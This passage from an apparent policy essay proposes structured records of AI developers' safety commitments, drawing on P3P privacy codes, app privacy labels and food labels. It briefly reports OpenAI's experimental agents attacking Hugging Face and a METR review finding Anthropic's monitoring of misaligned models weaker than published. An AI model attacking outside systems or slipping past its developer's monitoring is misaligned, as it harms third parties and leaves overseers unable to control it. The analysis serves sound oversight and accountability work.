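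Gallagher argues that the arrangement leaves Anthropic's detailed promises without legal force and its legally binding ones vague. In her reading, the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance without examining the promises that matter most. But a company that could be penalized for breaking any of its promises would probably make fewer ambitious ones, so merging the documents could shorten the voluntary policy without strengthening the legal one.

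A shared format could link the two documents without replacing either. Each commitment record would list its source document, whether the promise is legally binding, and the identifier of any matching promise in the other document. Readers could then see that OpenAI's High and Tier 2 nearly coincide, or that a voluntary promise has no legal counterpart. METR's (2025) template framework similarly marks which passages derive from California's law and which go beyond the legal texts.

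### Evidence the public cannot see

Even a clear promise can be hard to check if outsiders do not know which model it applies to. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

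Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations still applied. It later said it had also run further evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. A published identifier for the underlying model would have settled which model Deep Think was using.

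Dates can be missing too. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model's capability is Critical. In the Astra card it writes that, soon after the Hugging Face incident, it determined the model might reach that level, strengthened its controls, and paused work that did not yet comply. This is good evidence that OpenAI acted, but its account of internal use gives no dates for these steps, so an outsider can't tell how long any work continued without the required safeguards.

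Some commitments can be fulfilled without leaving a public trace. For example, OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. If it decides against an update, it doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it made that decision or forgot to.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a harder case because the disputed evidence is confidential. The threshold is met if AI has sped up the company's progress by a set amount, or if the company expects it to. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a commitment record, the trigger would be "observed OR expected", with only the second condition marked as met. Someone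 tracking only safety frameworks and system cards could easily have missed Anthropic's statement, because it appeared in a document for investors.

Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment, made with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

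An earlier METR review shows that public evidence can mislead in ways that comparing public texts could not reveal. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

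A record of fulfilment should therefore identify who has seen the evidence. A promise might be marked as kept because the company says so, because an outside reviewer saw the data, or because anyone can check. Outside reviewers may do more of their work inside companies in future. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The publication rules will largely determine how much a public tracker can use.

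### Who keeps track

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The group was still active in September 2026, when it published its findings on the risk tiers. It campaigns for stronger rules, so its interpretations are worth checking against the documents.

Individuals have also started trackers. One volunteer set up a public list of AI companies' commitments, and another published report cards for the safety frameworks in February 2025, around the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Both said they would keep their pages current, but it is unclear whether either still does. A project that depends on one person's free time is poorly suited to tracking companies that may revise a policy several times a year.

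Checking a single agreement on a fixed date is easier. *OpenAI Report Card* reviews OpenAI's conduct in the year after its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. One term required the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to add, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card judges that this met the minimum but missed the intent, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Readers can agree that the promise was kept and still disagree about the grade, so a tracker should record fulfilment and grade separately.

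Automated trackers do not depend on volunteers in the same way, but they can report changes that don't affect a developer's commitments. ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on August 11, but the only change it described was a new link to a featured article on the web page. Its *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* entry also describes the framework as having four tiers and a category for autonomous replication, when it has three tiers and a category for loss of control. ConductAtlas labels the entry as based on explicit wording in the document. If OpenAI published its commitments as records with stable identifiers, a program could compare only the commitments and copy the number of tiers instead of inferring it.

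## False and empty entries in P3P, a coded format for privacy policies

In 1997 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, launched something close to a commitment record for websites, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A website would state in code what data it collected and why, and a visitor's browser would compare that statement with the visitor's preferences. Version 1.0 came out in 2002. In 2010, researchers found errors in about a third of the short coded policies they collected, and Amazon's consisted of a single made-up word.

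### The full policy and the compact policy

A full P3P policy is a file in XML, a common format for labelled data. According to *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), the file names the legal entity responsible and gives the address of the ordinary privacy policy. It also lists the types of data the site collects, what the site uses them for, who receives them and how long the site keeps them. Visitors would not have to read the file themselves. In the specification's example, a shopper sets her browser to warn her whenever a site asks for her telephone number. At the checkout page, the browser reads the shop's policy and warns her, and she decides whether to go on.

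Most P3P entries come from fixed lists of 17 data categories, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention periods. Cranor gives these counts in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* but later swaps the first two numbers. The list of W3C's terms in Leon, Cranor and colleagues' *Token Attempt* (2010) confirms 17 categories and 12 purposes.

P3P also has a shorter format for cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a browser. A compact policy is a line of short codes, called tokens, that the site sends along with the cookie. Compact policies are optional, but a site that sends one must also publish a full policy. Leon and colleagues found this compact policy on 4,360 sites:

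`NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM`

| Token | Type of entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `NOI` | Access | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| `ADM` | Purpose | Running the website and its systems |
| `DEV` | Purpose | Research and development, without connecting data to the visitor |
| `PSAi` | Purpose | Analysis that may link data to an ID code but not to a person's identity; the `i` means only if the visitor opts in |
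| `COM` | Data | Details of the visitor's computer |
| `NAV` | Data | Pages visited and time spent on each |
| `OUR` | Recipient | The site and companies that act for it |
| `OTRo` | Recipient | Companies that answer to the site but may have other privacy policies; the `o` means unless the visitor opts out |
| `STP` | Retention | Only as long as the stated purpose requires |
| `IND` | Retention | Possibly forever |
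| `DEM` | Data | Demographic details such as age or income |

`STP` and `IND` can both be true, even though they look contradictory, because a compact policy merges everything in the full policy. The site might delete some data quickly and keep other data forever, but the tokens don't show which.

### How Internet Explorer decided

Internet Explorer 6, which Microsoft released in August 2001, was the first major browser to act on P3P. It could display a full policy if the user asked for one, but it used only the compact policy to decide what to do with a cookie. Microsoft (2001) announced the rules for the default setting, which few users ever changed:

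1. The browser checked whether the cookie came from the site the user was visiting or from a third party, such as an advertising network with content on the page.
2. If a third-party cookie had no compact policy, the browser blocked it. It accepted the visited site's own cookies without one.
3. If there was a compact policy, the browser looked for signs that the cookie was "unsatisfactory". This meant that the site used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes, or outside the stated purpose, without giving the user a choice.
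4. The browser blocked unsatisfactory third-party cookies, and kept unsatisfactory cookies from the visited site only until the user closed the browser. It accepted the rest.

Microsoft's *Privacy Templates* explains the matching in the third step. A rule applies if the compact policy contains every token the rule names and none that it excludes. If no rule applies, the browser accepts the cookie by default. The policy in the table above mentions no names, addresses or other identifying data, so the browser would accept its cookie even from an advertiser.

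These rules gave advertisers and other companies that relied on third-party cookies a strong reason to adopt P3P. eWeek's *IE* (2001) reports that some internet companies were complaining about the default setting within two months of the browser's release.

### The fight over the vocabulary

P3P's designers originally wanted browsers and websites to negotiate over privacy through offers and counteroffers. They dropped this idea so that sites could adopt P3P without new server software, as Cranor (2002) recounts in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design*. This left the vocabulary as the main subject of debate.

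Several data protection authorities took part, including those of France, Ontario and Hong Kong, but at least 22 of the 35 members of the final working group represented companies, according to McGeveran's *Programmed Privacy Promises*. Cranor, who chaired the group, writes that members often rejected proposals that would have helped their employers.

One dispute was over how finely to classify the recipients of data. Some members thought consumers only wanted to know whether a site shared their data. Company representatives wanted finer distinctions, because consumers might object less to some kinds of sharing than to others. Members proposed separate terms for parent companies, subsidiaries, business partners and many other recipients, and at one point Cranor counted about three dozen. The group compromised on six. When Cranor later designed software to show P3P policies to users, she found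 no use for more than three.

The group also argued about what counts as "personally identifiable" data. It was unclear whether an internet address should count if someone could in theory trace it to a person but the website could not. Many American members expected a strict definition, while the data protection authorities preferred a test based on what the site itself could reasonably do. The group adopted the authorities' test and changed the term to "identified data".

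Critics called P3P's vocabulary both too complicated and too coarse. It had four terms for profiling, which differed by whether the site knew the person's identity and whether it used the profile for analysis or for decisions. A fifth term covered customizing a single visit. Policy writers often confused these terms. They also misused the "historical" purpose on ordinary commercial sites, though W3C intended it for records that a law requires someone to preserve.

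The complaint that P3P's vocabulary was too coarse was strongest for compact policies. Suppose a site shares anonymous preferences with other companies but keeps contact details to itself. Its compact policy has to list both kinds of data and the outside recipients together, so the site appears to share both. W3C drafted a fix for version 1.1, but too few software makers supported the new version, and the working group closed in 2006. Cranor thought the complaint had less merit for the full vocabulary, because few critics could name a practice that the vocabulary didn't cover.

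Some privacy advocates opposed P3P altogether. They doubted that clearer notices would improve privacy, and some feared that companies would use P3P as an argument against new laws.

### Conflicts between code and prose

In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor, Egelman and colleagues (2007) found P3P on about 10% of the sites returned by typical web searches and 21% of those returned by shopping searches. Government sites had the highest rate because a 2002 federal law required agencies to publish machine-readable privacy policies, but only 39% of the results with ".gov" addresses had one.

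Of 14,720 full P3P policies, 73% broke the rules of the format. Most of these mistakes were harmless, such as naming an outdated version of the standard, but software could not evaluate 9% of the policies because their errors were too serious.

The researchers then looked at the 21 most popular sites that had both a full P3P policy and an ordinary one. Students coded each ordinary policy in P3P's terms, which took 20 to 40 minutes per policy, and software compared the result with the site's P3P policy. Each site had between four and 17 conflicts. Eleven sites mentioned sharing data with third parties in their ordinary policies but not in their P3P policies, although some shared it only with the user's consent.

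Wachovia, a bank, made some of the worst mistakes. Customers could open accounts online, but the bank's coded policy listed no contact details or government identification numbers among the data it collected. The coded policy also omitted marketing and sharing with affiliates, although Wachovia disclosed both in its prose policy. Wachovia also stated in the prose policy that it did not use P3P, and its customer service staff repeated this by email.

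Some sites instead disclosed more in their coded policies than in their prose. Yahoo's coded policy covered health and political information that its prose policy never mentioned, perhaps because the company hosted many other sites and wanted the coded policy to cover them all. The researchers generally could not tell whether the coded policy or the prose was right.

Cranor and colleagues concluded that coded policies were still "generally useful" for judging whether a site's privacy practices were good or bad. This seems generous, because when they tested both versions against a strict set of privacy preferences, the results differed for nine of the 21 sites. With a medium setting, they differed for eight.

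The format did have one clear benefit. Twelve of the sites didn't mention in their prose policies how long they kept data, but all twelve gave an answer in code because P3P required one.

### The study of 33,139 sites

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites. They could not tell what each site did with its data, so they looked for policies that broke P3P's rules regardless of the site's practices.

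| Error | What the software looked for | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid token | A code that is not on W3C's list | 3,839 (11.6%) |
| Missing token | No entry for access, purpose, recipient, retention or type of data | 6,402 (19.3%) |
| Conflict over analysis | The site analyzes identified individuals but collects no identifying data | 3,977 (12.0%) |
| Conflict over marketing | The site contacts people to sell to them but collects no contact details | 3,899 (11.8%) |
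| Any error, including rarer conflicts | | 11,176 (33.7%) |

Some policies had several errors. The test for missing tokens exempted sites that declared they held no identifiable data. The researchers also ignored an unnecessary letter on one token, a common but harmless mistake. Counting it would have added another 16% of sites.

Six web domains, several of which hosted many sites, accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. Counting each different policy only once per domain lowers the error rate to 23.7%. However, the tests could miss policies that were false but consistent, so the true share of misleading policies may have been higher than either error rate.

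The policy decoded above passed every test, but it came from a 2002 blog post that recommended it as a way to get cookies past Internet Explorer. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no ordinary privacy policy on half of them, and none of the policies on the other half matched the tokens.

Microsoft's support website suggested another common policy, `CAO PSA OUR`, as a fix for pages that lost cookies when they displayed content in a frame. The policy is invalid because it has no entry for retention or type of data, yet 2,756 sites used it. Many people who copied such policies were probably just trying to get their sites to work. In *P3P sucks* (2007), a blog post about unblocking cookies, a programmer complains about how little information there was on what the browser required.

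Only 7,016 of the sites (21%) had the full policy that P3P required. Among sites whose compact policies contained errors, the figure was 9.9%, which suggests that many of them wanted the compact policy only for its effect on the browser.

Under its default setting, Internet Explorer would have classified only 263 of the 11,176 faulty policies as unsatisfactory, leaving cookies unblocked in about 98% of cases.

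### Why made-up tokens worked

A P3P policy lists what a site does, and anything not listed counts as something the site doesn't do. A policy with no meaningful tokens therefore amounted to a promise to do nothing with the data. Internet Explorer searched for forbidden combinations of tokens but didn't check that the required tokens were present or that the tokens were valid. The table shows how the browser treated third-party cookies by default.

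| What the site sent | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked the cookie |
| An accurate policy admitting secondary uses of personal data, with no choice for the user | Blocked the cookie |
| An accurate policy admitting the same uses, with a way to opt out | Accepted the cookie |
| `AMZN` | Accepted the cookie |

The last row is Amazon's actual policy in 2010. Facebook's policy in 2009 was the single word `HONK`. By August 2010 it was `DSP LAW`, two real tokens that mean only that there are ways to resolve privacy disputes and that a law may determine the remedy. After the study came out, Facebook replaced these with a link to an explanation and a sentence saying it had no P3P policy. The browser could not read the sentence, so it still accepted Facebook's cookies. Google's policy was a similar sentence.

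Microsoft later added a stricter check to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any compact policy containing an unknown token (Microsoft, *Strict P3P Validation*, 2013). Users had to find the option and turn it on. The check would have caught `AMZN` and `HONK` but apparently not `DSP LAW`, because `DSP` and `LAW` are both valid tokens. Leon and colleagues had wanted the browser to check for missing and conflicting tokens too. They expected sites to correct their policies in response, though perhaps by replacing the errors with ones that are harder to detect.

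### Who was to blame

Cranor argues that companies had too little reason to adopt P3P and no reason to use it truthfully. Government pressure had faded by the time the standard was ready in 2002. After that, most companies that adopted it did so to keep Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies, and any policy without forbidden tokens was enough to do that.

Regulators could probably have changed this. At a workshop in 2002, officials from the European Commission, Ontario and New York said that a coded policy binds a company just as its written privacy policy does. W3C's rules prohibited false or misleading statements but left enforcement to the law. By June 2012, however, no regulator had taken public enforcement action over a P3P policy.

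Users sued Amazon in March 2011, and a judge dismissed the case that December, largely because they had not alleged any harm. They revised their complaint, and in June 2012 the judge allowed one claim to proceed. Other users sued Facebook and Google in 2012.

Private certification did not help either. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34%) contained errors, about the same rate as in the whole sample. TRUSTe acknowledged that it did not review P3P policies and had no plans to start.

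Amazon and Facebook blamed the format. Amazon replaced `AMZN` with a compact policy that appeared valid, but said the "binary limitations" of the code kept it from publishing a full one. Facebook called the standard out of date and pointed out that most modern browsers didn't fully support it.

This is partly true. Cranor thinks an accurate compact policy might have overstated how Facebook used data and would probably have led Internet Explorer to block its cookies. Sending no policy would have had the same result. Facebook had reason to dislike both options, but that did not entitle it to avoid choosing between them. Amazon's objection to the full policy is weaker, because W3C told sites to pick the closest terms and explain the differences in prose.

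P3P remained in place for years after most of the industry had lost interest. Microsoft removed it from Windows 10, and W3C retired the specification in 2018.

### What carries over to AI developers

An empty record would usually look worse for an AI developer than an empty P3P policy did for a website. P3P's terms mostly described things that visitors might dislike, so leaving them out made a site look better. Most fields in a commitment record describe promises, and a developer that leaves them blank appears to promise less. But leaving the exceptions field blank makes a promise look unconditional, so a schema should require the developer to write "none" if there are no exceptions.

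Checking would also be far easier than it was for P3P. Nobody could read the privacy policies of 33,139 websites, but a few reviewers could compare every record from twelve developers with the framework it came from. The reviewers would catch false entries that pass automated tests but contradict the framework, though not false descriptions of a developer's conduct that appear in both the record and the framework.

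Being well known does not keep a company's entries accurate. Of the 100 most visited websites in 2010, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. That rate is slightly higher than in the full sample, though with so few sites the difference could be chance. Anyone who checked with the right software could have seen Amazon's made-up token. Watchdog groups already read AI developers' frameworks closely, so a similar entry would probably not last long. An auditor might still check only the prose, as TRUSTe did, unless its instructions also cover the records.

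When a developer publishes a promise both in prose and as a coded record, the two may conflict. The developer could say in advance which version prevails, but if the prose always prevails, the developer has little reason to keep the record accurate. A better rule would treat both as binding and have each record quote the sentence it encodes. Wachovia's mistakes would have been hard to miss if its coded policy had appeared next to the prose. The schema should also avoid distinctions that authors can't apply reliably. In the comparison of 21 sites, P3P's terms for profiling and customization accounted for more than 70% of the conflicts over purpose.

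The hardest problem is deciding what to reward. Few developers may publish records if they gain nothing from doing so, but a government that bought AI models only from developers with records, without checking what the records contained, would repeat the mistake made with Internet Explorer. Before accepting a record, it could at least require an answer in every field and a comparison with the framework. It would also have to accept candid answers such as "discretionary" or "no threshold set". Otherwise an honest developer would lose the contract to one that filled the same fields with meaningless answers.

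## Whether privacy labels inform readers and tell the truth

W3C designed P3P's coded policies for browsers to read, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also turned them into tables for people, which they called privacy labels after the nutrition labels on food. Apple and Google later added privacy labels to their app stores. App developers fill these in themselves, and studies have found errors in a large share of the labels.

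### Finding answers in a table

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and two colleagues tested the Carnegie Mellon label online with 764 people. They compared five formats: the full table, a shorter table, a short standardized text, an ordinary prose policy and a layered policy (a one-page summary with links to the full text). People found information faster and more accurately with the standardized formats, and enjoyed reading them more. Cranor thinks the table works partly because each kind of information is always in the same place, so people learn where to look.

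Layered policies did less well. Their headings are standardized, but companies write what they like underneath. According to Cranor, participants didn't know where to look for particular facts and couldn't tell when the summary had left something out.

Kelley, Cranor and others had found a similar problem in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, which tested 749 people online using six companies' policies. Readers of layered policies answered faster than readers of ordinary prose but less accurately. Readers of a third format, which described each practice in standard sentences, answered the harder questions more accurately than readers of prose. Readers could not reliably understand the companies' practices from any of the three formats.

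Safety frameworks could have the same problem as layered policies if developers adopted the Frontier Model Forum's five headings and wrote freely under each.

The US government reached a similar conclusion about tables when it developed a standard privacy notice for banks. Out-Law News' *Privacy notices work best in table form, says US Government research* describes a test in which researchers compared several invented notices with a typical bank notice of the time. The notice in table form scored highest on a range of comprehension measures. Federal agencies published the final model notice, also a table, in 2009.

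### Paying more for privacy

People may understand a label and still ignore it when they shop. Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009) tested this by inviting 89 people to a laboratory to try out a new shopping search engine. Each participant bought two products with their own credit card. The researchers expected one to raise privacy concerns and the other to raise few.

Some participants saw a privacy meter, a row of up to five green boxes that summarized each shop's P3P policy. The researchers chose the shops so that those with the best policies charged the most, and arranged for some shops to adjust their prices.

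Most participants bought from the cheapest shop when there was no meter, but when there was one, a significant number paid extra to buy from a more private shop, especially for the sensitive product. The meter had the most influence when it appeared in the search results, before people had visited a shop. Timing mattered less for people who were willing to look at several sites.

The experiment shows that a simple rating can change what people buy, at least in a laboratory. But the meter measured only what shops said in their coded policies, which often contained errors. A shop with a false policy could have earned five green boxes and charged more for its goods as a result.

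### What the table left out

The first version of the label showed every P3P category, and users found it overwhelming. The designers then reduced 17 categories of data to ten rows, and 12 purposes and six types of recipient to six columns. Cranor lists the main changes:

| P3P's categories | The label's category |
|---|---|
| Physical contact details; online contact details | Contact information |
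| Preferences; political and religious affiliations; messages | Preferences |
| Login IDs; pages visited; activity on the site; details of the computer | Your activity on this site |
| Four kinds of profiling | Profiling |
| Three kinds of outside company | Other companies |

A site that records its visitors' religion therefore looks the same as one that records their taste in music. Cranor accepts that some readers would care about such differences but thinks most don't need to see them. The full P3P policy still contains the detail, so software could show it to anyone who clicked on a cell.

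This is a reasonable compromise for shoppers, but the people most likely to read AI developers' commitments are auditors, regulators, journalists and researchers, who need the details that a consumer label omits. For example, a plain "yes" on outside testing would not show whether the promise is discretionary or has exceptions.

Specialists would do better with the full commitment record and a summary that links to it. The consumer experiments can't show how much a record would help them, because people who read safety frameworks for a living may already know where to look. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of auditors OpenAI's cybersecurity clause in prose and the other half the same clause as a record, then asking them all when its safeguards are due. If the answers varied as much with the record as with the prose, the format would have added little.

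### App labels compared with policies and behavior

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Apple asks developers which of 32 items of data an app collects and for which of six purposes. Google lists 38 types of data in 14 categories and asks separately which ones an app collects and which it shares. Both companies leave developers responsible for the answers.

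Researchers have checked these answers mainly by running the apps or by comparing the labels with the apps' privacy policies. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran iPhone apps and recorded the data they sent. Arkalakis and colleagues, cited in *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026), tested Android apps by running them. Mozilla (2023) read the policies and compared them with the labels, while *PrivPRISM* and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used language models to extract what the policies disclosed.

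| Study | Apps | What the labels were compared with | Apps with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iPhone | Data the apps sent | 67% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Nearly 5,000 on Android | The apps' behavior | 81% |
| Mozilla | 40 popular ones on Android | Privacy policies | 78%, about half of them serious |
| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 games on Android | Privacy policies | 53% |
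| Silva and colleagues | 1,711 other Android apps | Privacy policies | 61% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 on Android | Privacy policies | Over 90% |

These percentages are not error rates for the app stores as a whole. Xiao and colleagues, for example, chose apps that used sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their policies. They installed each app on an iPhone, had software tap through it for three minutes, and intercepted the data the app requested from the phone and the data it sent out. If the phone gave the app an advertising identifier and the same identifier appeared in the outgoing traffic, the app had collected it. A separate program inferred the purpose from clues such as where the data went.

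Students who explored 81 of the apps by hand found mismatches in 64 of them. The automated test missed around four in ten of the mismatches the students found, partly because it could not get past many login screens. Of the mismatches it did report, 89% were correct.

The figure of over 90% needs more caution. Khatun and Bello made 28 comparisons for each app, one for collection and one for sharing in each of Google's 14 categories. If their software misread one comparison in 20, and its errors were independent, then 76% (1 − 0.95²⁸) of apps whose labels matched their policies perfectly would still appear to have a mismatch. Their other main result, that labels and policies disagreed on about a third of individual disclosures, is more informative because a 5% error rate could not explain that much disagreement.

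A mismatch between a label and a privacy policy also doesn't show which one is wrong. Silva and colleagues found that 65% of the games shared a policy with at least one other game, and 21 policies each covered more than 20 games. A developer with one broad policy for all its games may list data that a particular game never collects. In that case, the label could be more accurate than the policy.

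Agreement between a privacy label and a privacy policy is also weak evidence that the label is accurate. Xiao and colleagues found 2,346 apps whose labels were consistent with their privacy policies but which sent data that neither document mentioned. Likewise, an AI developer's commitment record could match its framework even if the developer's conduct did not.

### Confusion and concealment

Many developers seem to get their labels wrong by mistake. *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Soliman, 2026) drew on the experiences of 683 Android developers, 41 of whom answered a survey. They were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less confident about matching that data to Google's categories. Some worried that Google would reject their apps over a discrepancy.

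Google's definition of "collects" partly explains why privacy labels omit some of the data that apps access. According to *KeyDroid* (2025), Google counts data as collected only if it leaves the user's device. Silva and colleagues estimated from the code of mobile games that labels disclosed 36% of the apps' potential accesses to sensitive data, but some of the undisclosed data may never have left the phone, in which case developers were right not to declare it.

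The definition of sharing has a larger gap. Developers need not declare data they pass to "service providers", so they can follow the definition exactly and still mislead readers. Mozilla found that TikTok and Twitter denied on their labels that they shared data with third parties, although both disclosed such sharing in their privacy policies. Mozilla blamed loopholes like this one for making misleading labels easy to produce, and asked Google to widen its definitions.

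Developers also depend on what other companies tell them. Most apps contain software kits from outside firms, for example to show advertisements or count users, and Apple holds the app's developer responsible for the data these kits collect. Xiao and colleagues checked the labeling advice that came with 18 popular kits and found problems in 14 cases. AppsFlyer, an analytics company, said its kit did not collect precise locations, but the researchers saw it send exact coordinates. They suspect AppsFlyer misunderstood Apple's definition of "precise", which depends on the number of decimal places in the coordinates.

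Facebook's advice said only that the company "may" receive certain data. Of the 908 apps in the study that used Facebook's kit, 694 did not disclose what the kit collected. The vague wording can't explain all of these omissions, but it gives little help to a developer who must choose from a form's fixed answers.

Other errors are harder to explain as confusion. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps whose developers said they used data to make the app work when they actually used it for advertising. Users tend to accept the first purpose more readily, so developers had a motive to choose it. One union's app sent members' social security numbers to a messaging service without declaring this on its label. The service received only what the developer chose to send, so the developer almost certainly knew.

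Appy Pie, which builds apps for small businesses, had 15 apps with faulty labels in the study. All 15 were labeled as collecting no data, which contradicted their own privacy policies or descriptions. Another 169 apps sent sensitive data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules may not require developers to declare it. Xiao and colleagues call this abuse of the rules, but it could also be an ordinary way of opening a web page.

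Khatun and Bello found that most mismatches came from labels that left out something in the privacy policy. Developers might leave things out because they have something to hide or because they do not know what their apps collect, so the omissions alone do not establish motive. Notifying developers of their errors and seeing which of them made corrections would be better evidence.

App stores are well placed to check whether privacy labels are accurate. *KeyDroid* notes that Google could often verify for itself whether an app collects sensitive data. Mozilla wanted Google to publish quarterly reports on what it had done about apps whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies.

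### Thousands of banks on one form

Researchers could compare the answers on the standard bank notice directly with the law, which they couldn't do with app labels. The form lists reasons for sharing a customer's data, and for each one the bank states whether it shares the data and whether the customer can limit the sharing. Banks don't have to use the form, but most do.

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (2016), Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur used software to read the notices of 6,191 institutions. They found large differences between institutions of the same type, so customers who cared about privacy had a real choice. Large institutions shared more customer data than small ones. The software also identified institutions that contradicted themselves or appeared to deny customers a choice that the law required.

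One such check can use the row on sharing data with unaffiliated companies for marketing. Federal law generally gives customers the right to refuse this sharing.

| Does the bank share? | Can the customer limit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Consistent with the law |
| No | We don't share | Consistent with the law |
| Yes | No | Possible violation |
| No | Yes | Contradictory |

A "possible violation" might only mean that someone at the bank filled in the form wrongly, but an investigator would still have a short list to start from. Compiling that list from thousands of prose policies would have taken a great deal of work. It was possible here because the forms used fixed wording and a legal rule made one combination of answers suspect.

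AI developers would gain less from this kind of search, because a person can read twelve frameworks. It would be more useful for checking many system cards against the framework versions in force when each model came out. Like the bank study, it would test only what companies had written.

### What outsiders can measure

Xiao and colleagues could go beyond written statements because anyone can install an app and watch what it sends. But they could not check whether a company links data to the user's identity, as disclosed on Apple's label, because this usually happens on the company's servers. For example, Apple's Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier. Only News is labeled as linking it to the user, and an observer can't see this difference from the phone.

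Much of what AI developers promise is hidden in the same way. The table shows what outsiders with ordinary access to released models could test for several kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dishonesty on a test below a set limit | The released model's score on the test | The developer's results before release |
| Prevent users from getting help with weapons | Whether the released model refuses | How well the developer monitors accounts |
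| Publish a risk tier for each model | Whether the tier appears in the system card | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Protect model weights from theft | Very little | The security controls |
| Apply safeguards to internal use | Very little | Which models staff use, and under what controls |
| Wait 14 days before using a model for research | Very little | When researchers first used it |

Outside tests are most useful for the first two rows, but they have limits even there. A developer may change a model after release or serve different versions to different customers. And if one tester fails to get dangerous help from a model, a more skilled tester might still succeed.

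For the last three rows, outsiders usually learn about a failure only if it has effects beyond the company. The public found out about the behavior of OpenAI's experimental agents in July 2026 because the agents attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, nobody outside could have detected the problem by using the company's products.

A developer could therefore fill in a commitment record accurately, keep every promise that outsiders can test, and neglect the rest. App developers make more errors in privacy labels about data that goes to other companies than about data they handle themselves, but researchers can observe that traffic. To check conduct inside an AI company, someone would need access to security logs, dated test results and records of who used which model.

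## How companies respond to standard labels

App developers often filled in their privacy labels incorrectly, but labels can also lead companies to change their products. A company that has to publish how much sugar its cereal contains may decide to use less. Food is the best place to look for this effect, because researchers can compare recipes from before and after a label appears. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI safety commitments, so the conclusions below about commitment records are inferences from other fields.

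### What food labels changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries, all measuring the effects of introducing a label.

| What the studies measured | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
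| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people ate | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

The drop in trans fat is by far the largest effect, but the evidence for it comes from three studies. Companies also had other reasons to remove trans fat in those years, such as local bans and news about heart disease, so labels probably didn't cause the whole drop.

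Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) reports that labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or sugar in products, although few studies looked at these. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are additives, which companies may find easier to change than a food's natural contents.

The meta-analysis found no clear difference between compulsory and voluntary labels. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 studies and concluded that compulsory labels changed recipes more, and more consistently. This conclusion is probably the better guide, because the review had far more evidence on companies than the meta-analysis did. The review also found that two studies had tested labels with numbers but no judgment about whether the food was healthy,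 and that these labels had no effect on recipes.

### Cereals just under the limit

Chile has required black warning labels on many packaged foods since June 2016. A product with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat needs one label for each limit it exceeds. The first limits for solid food included 350 calories and 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams.

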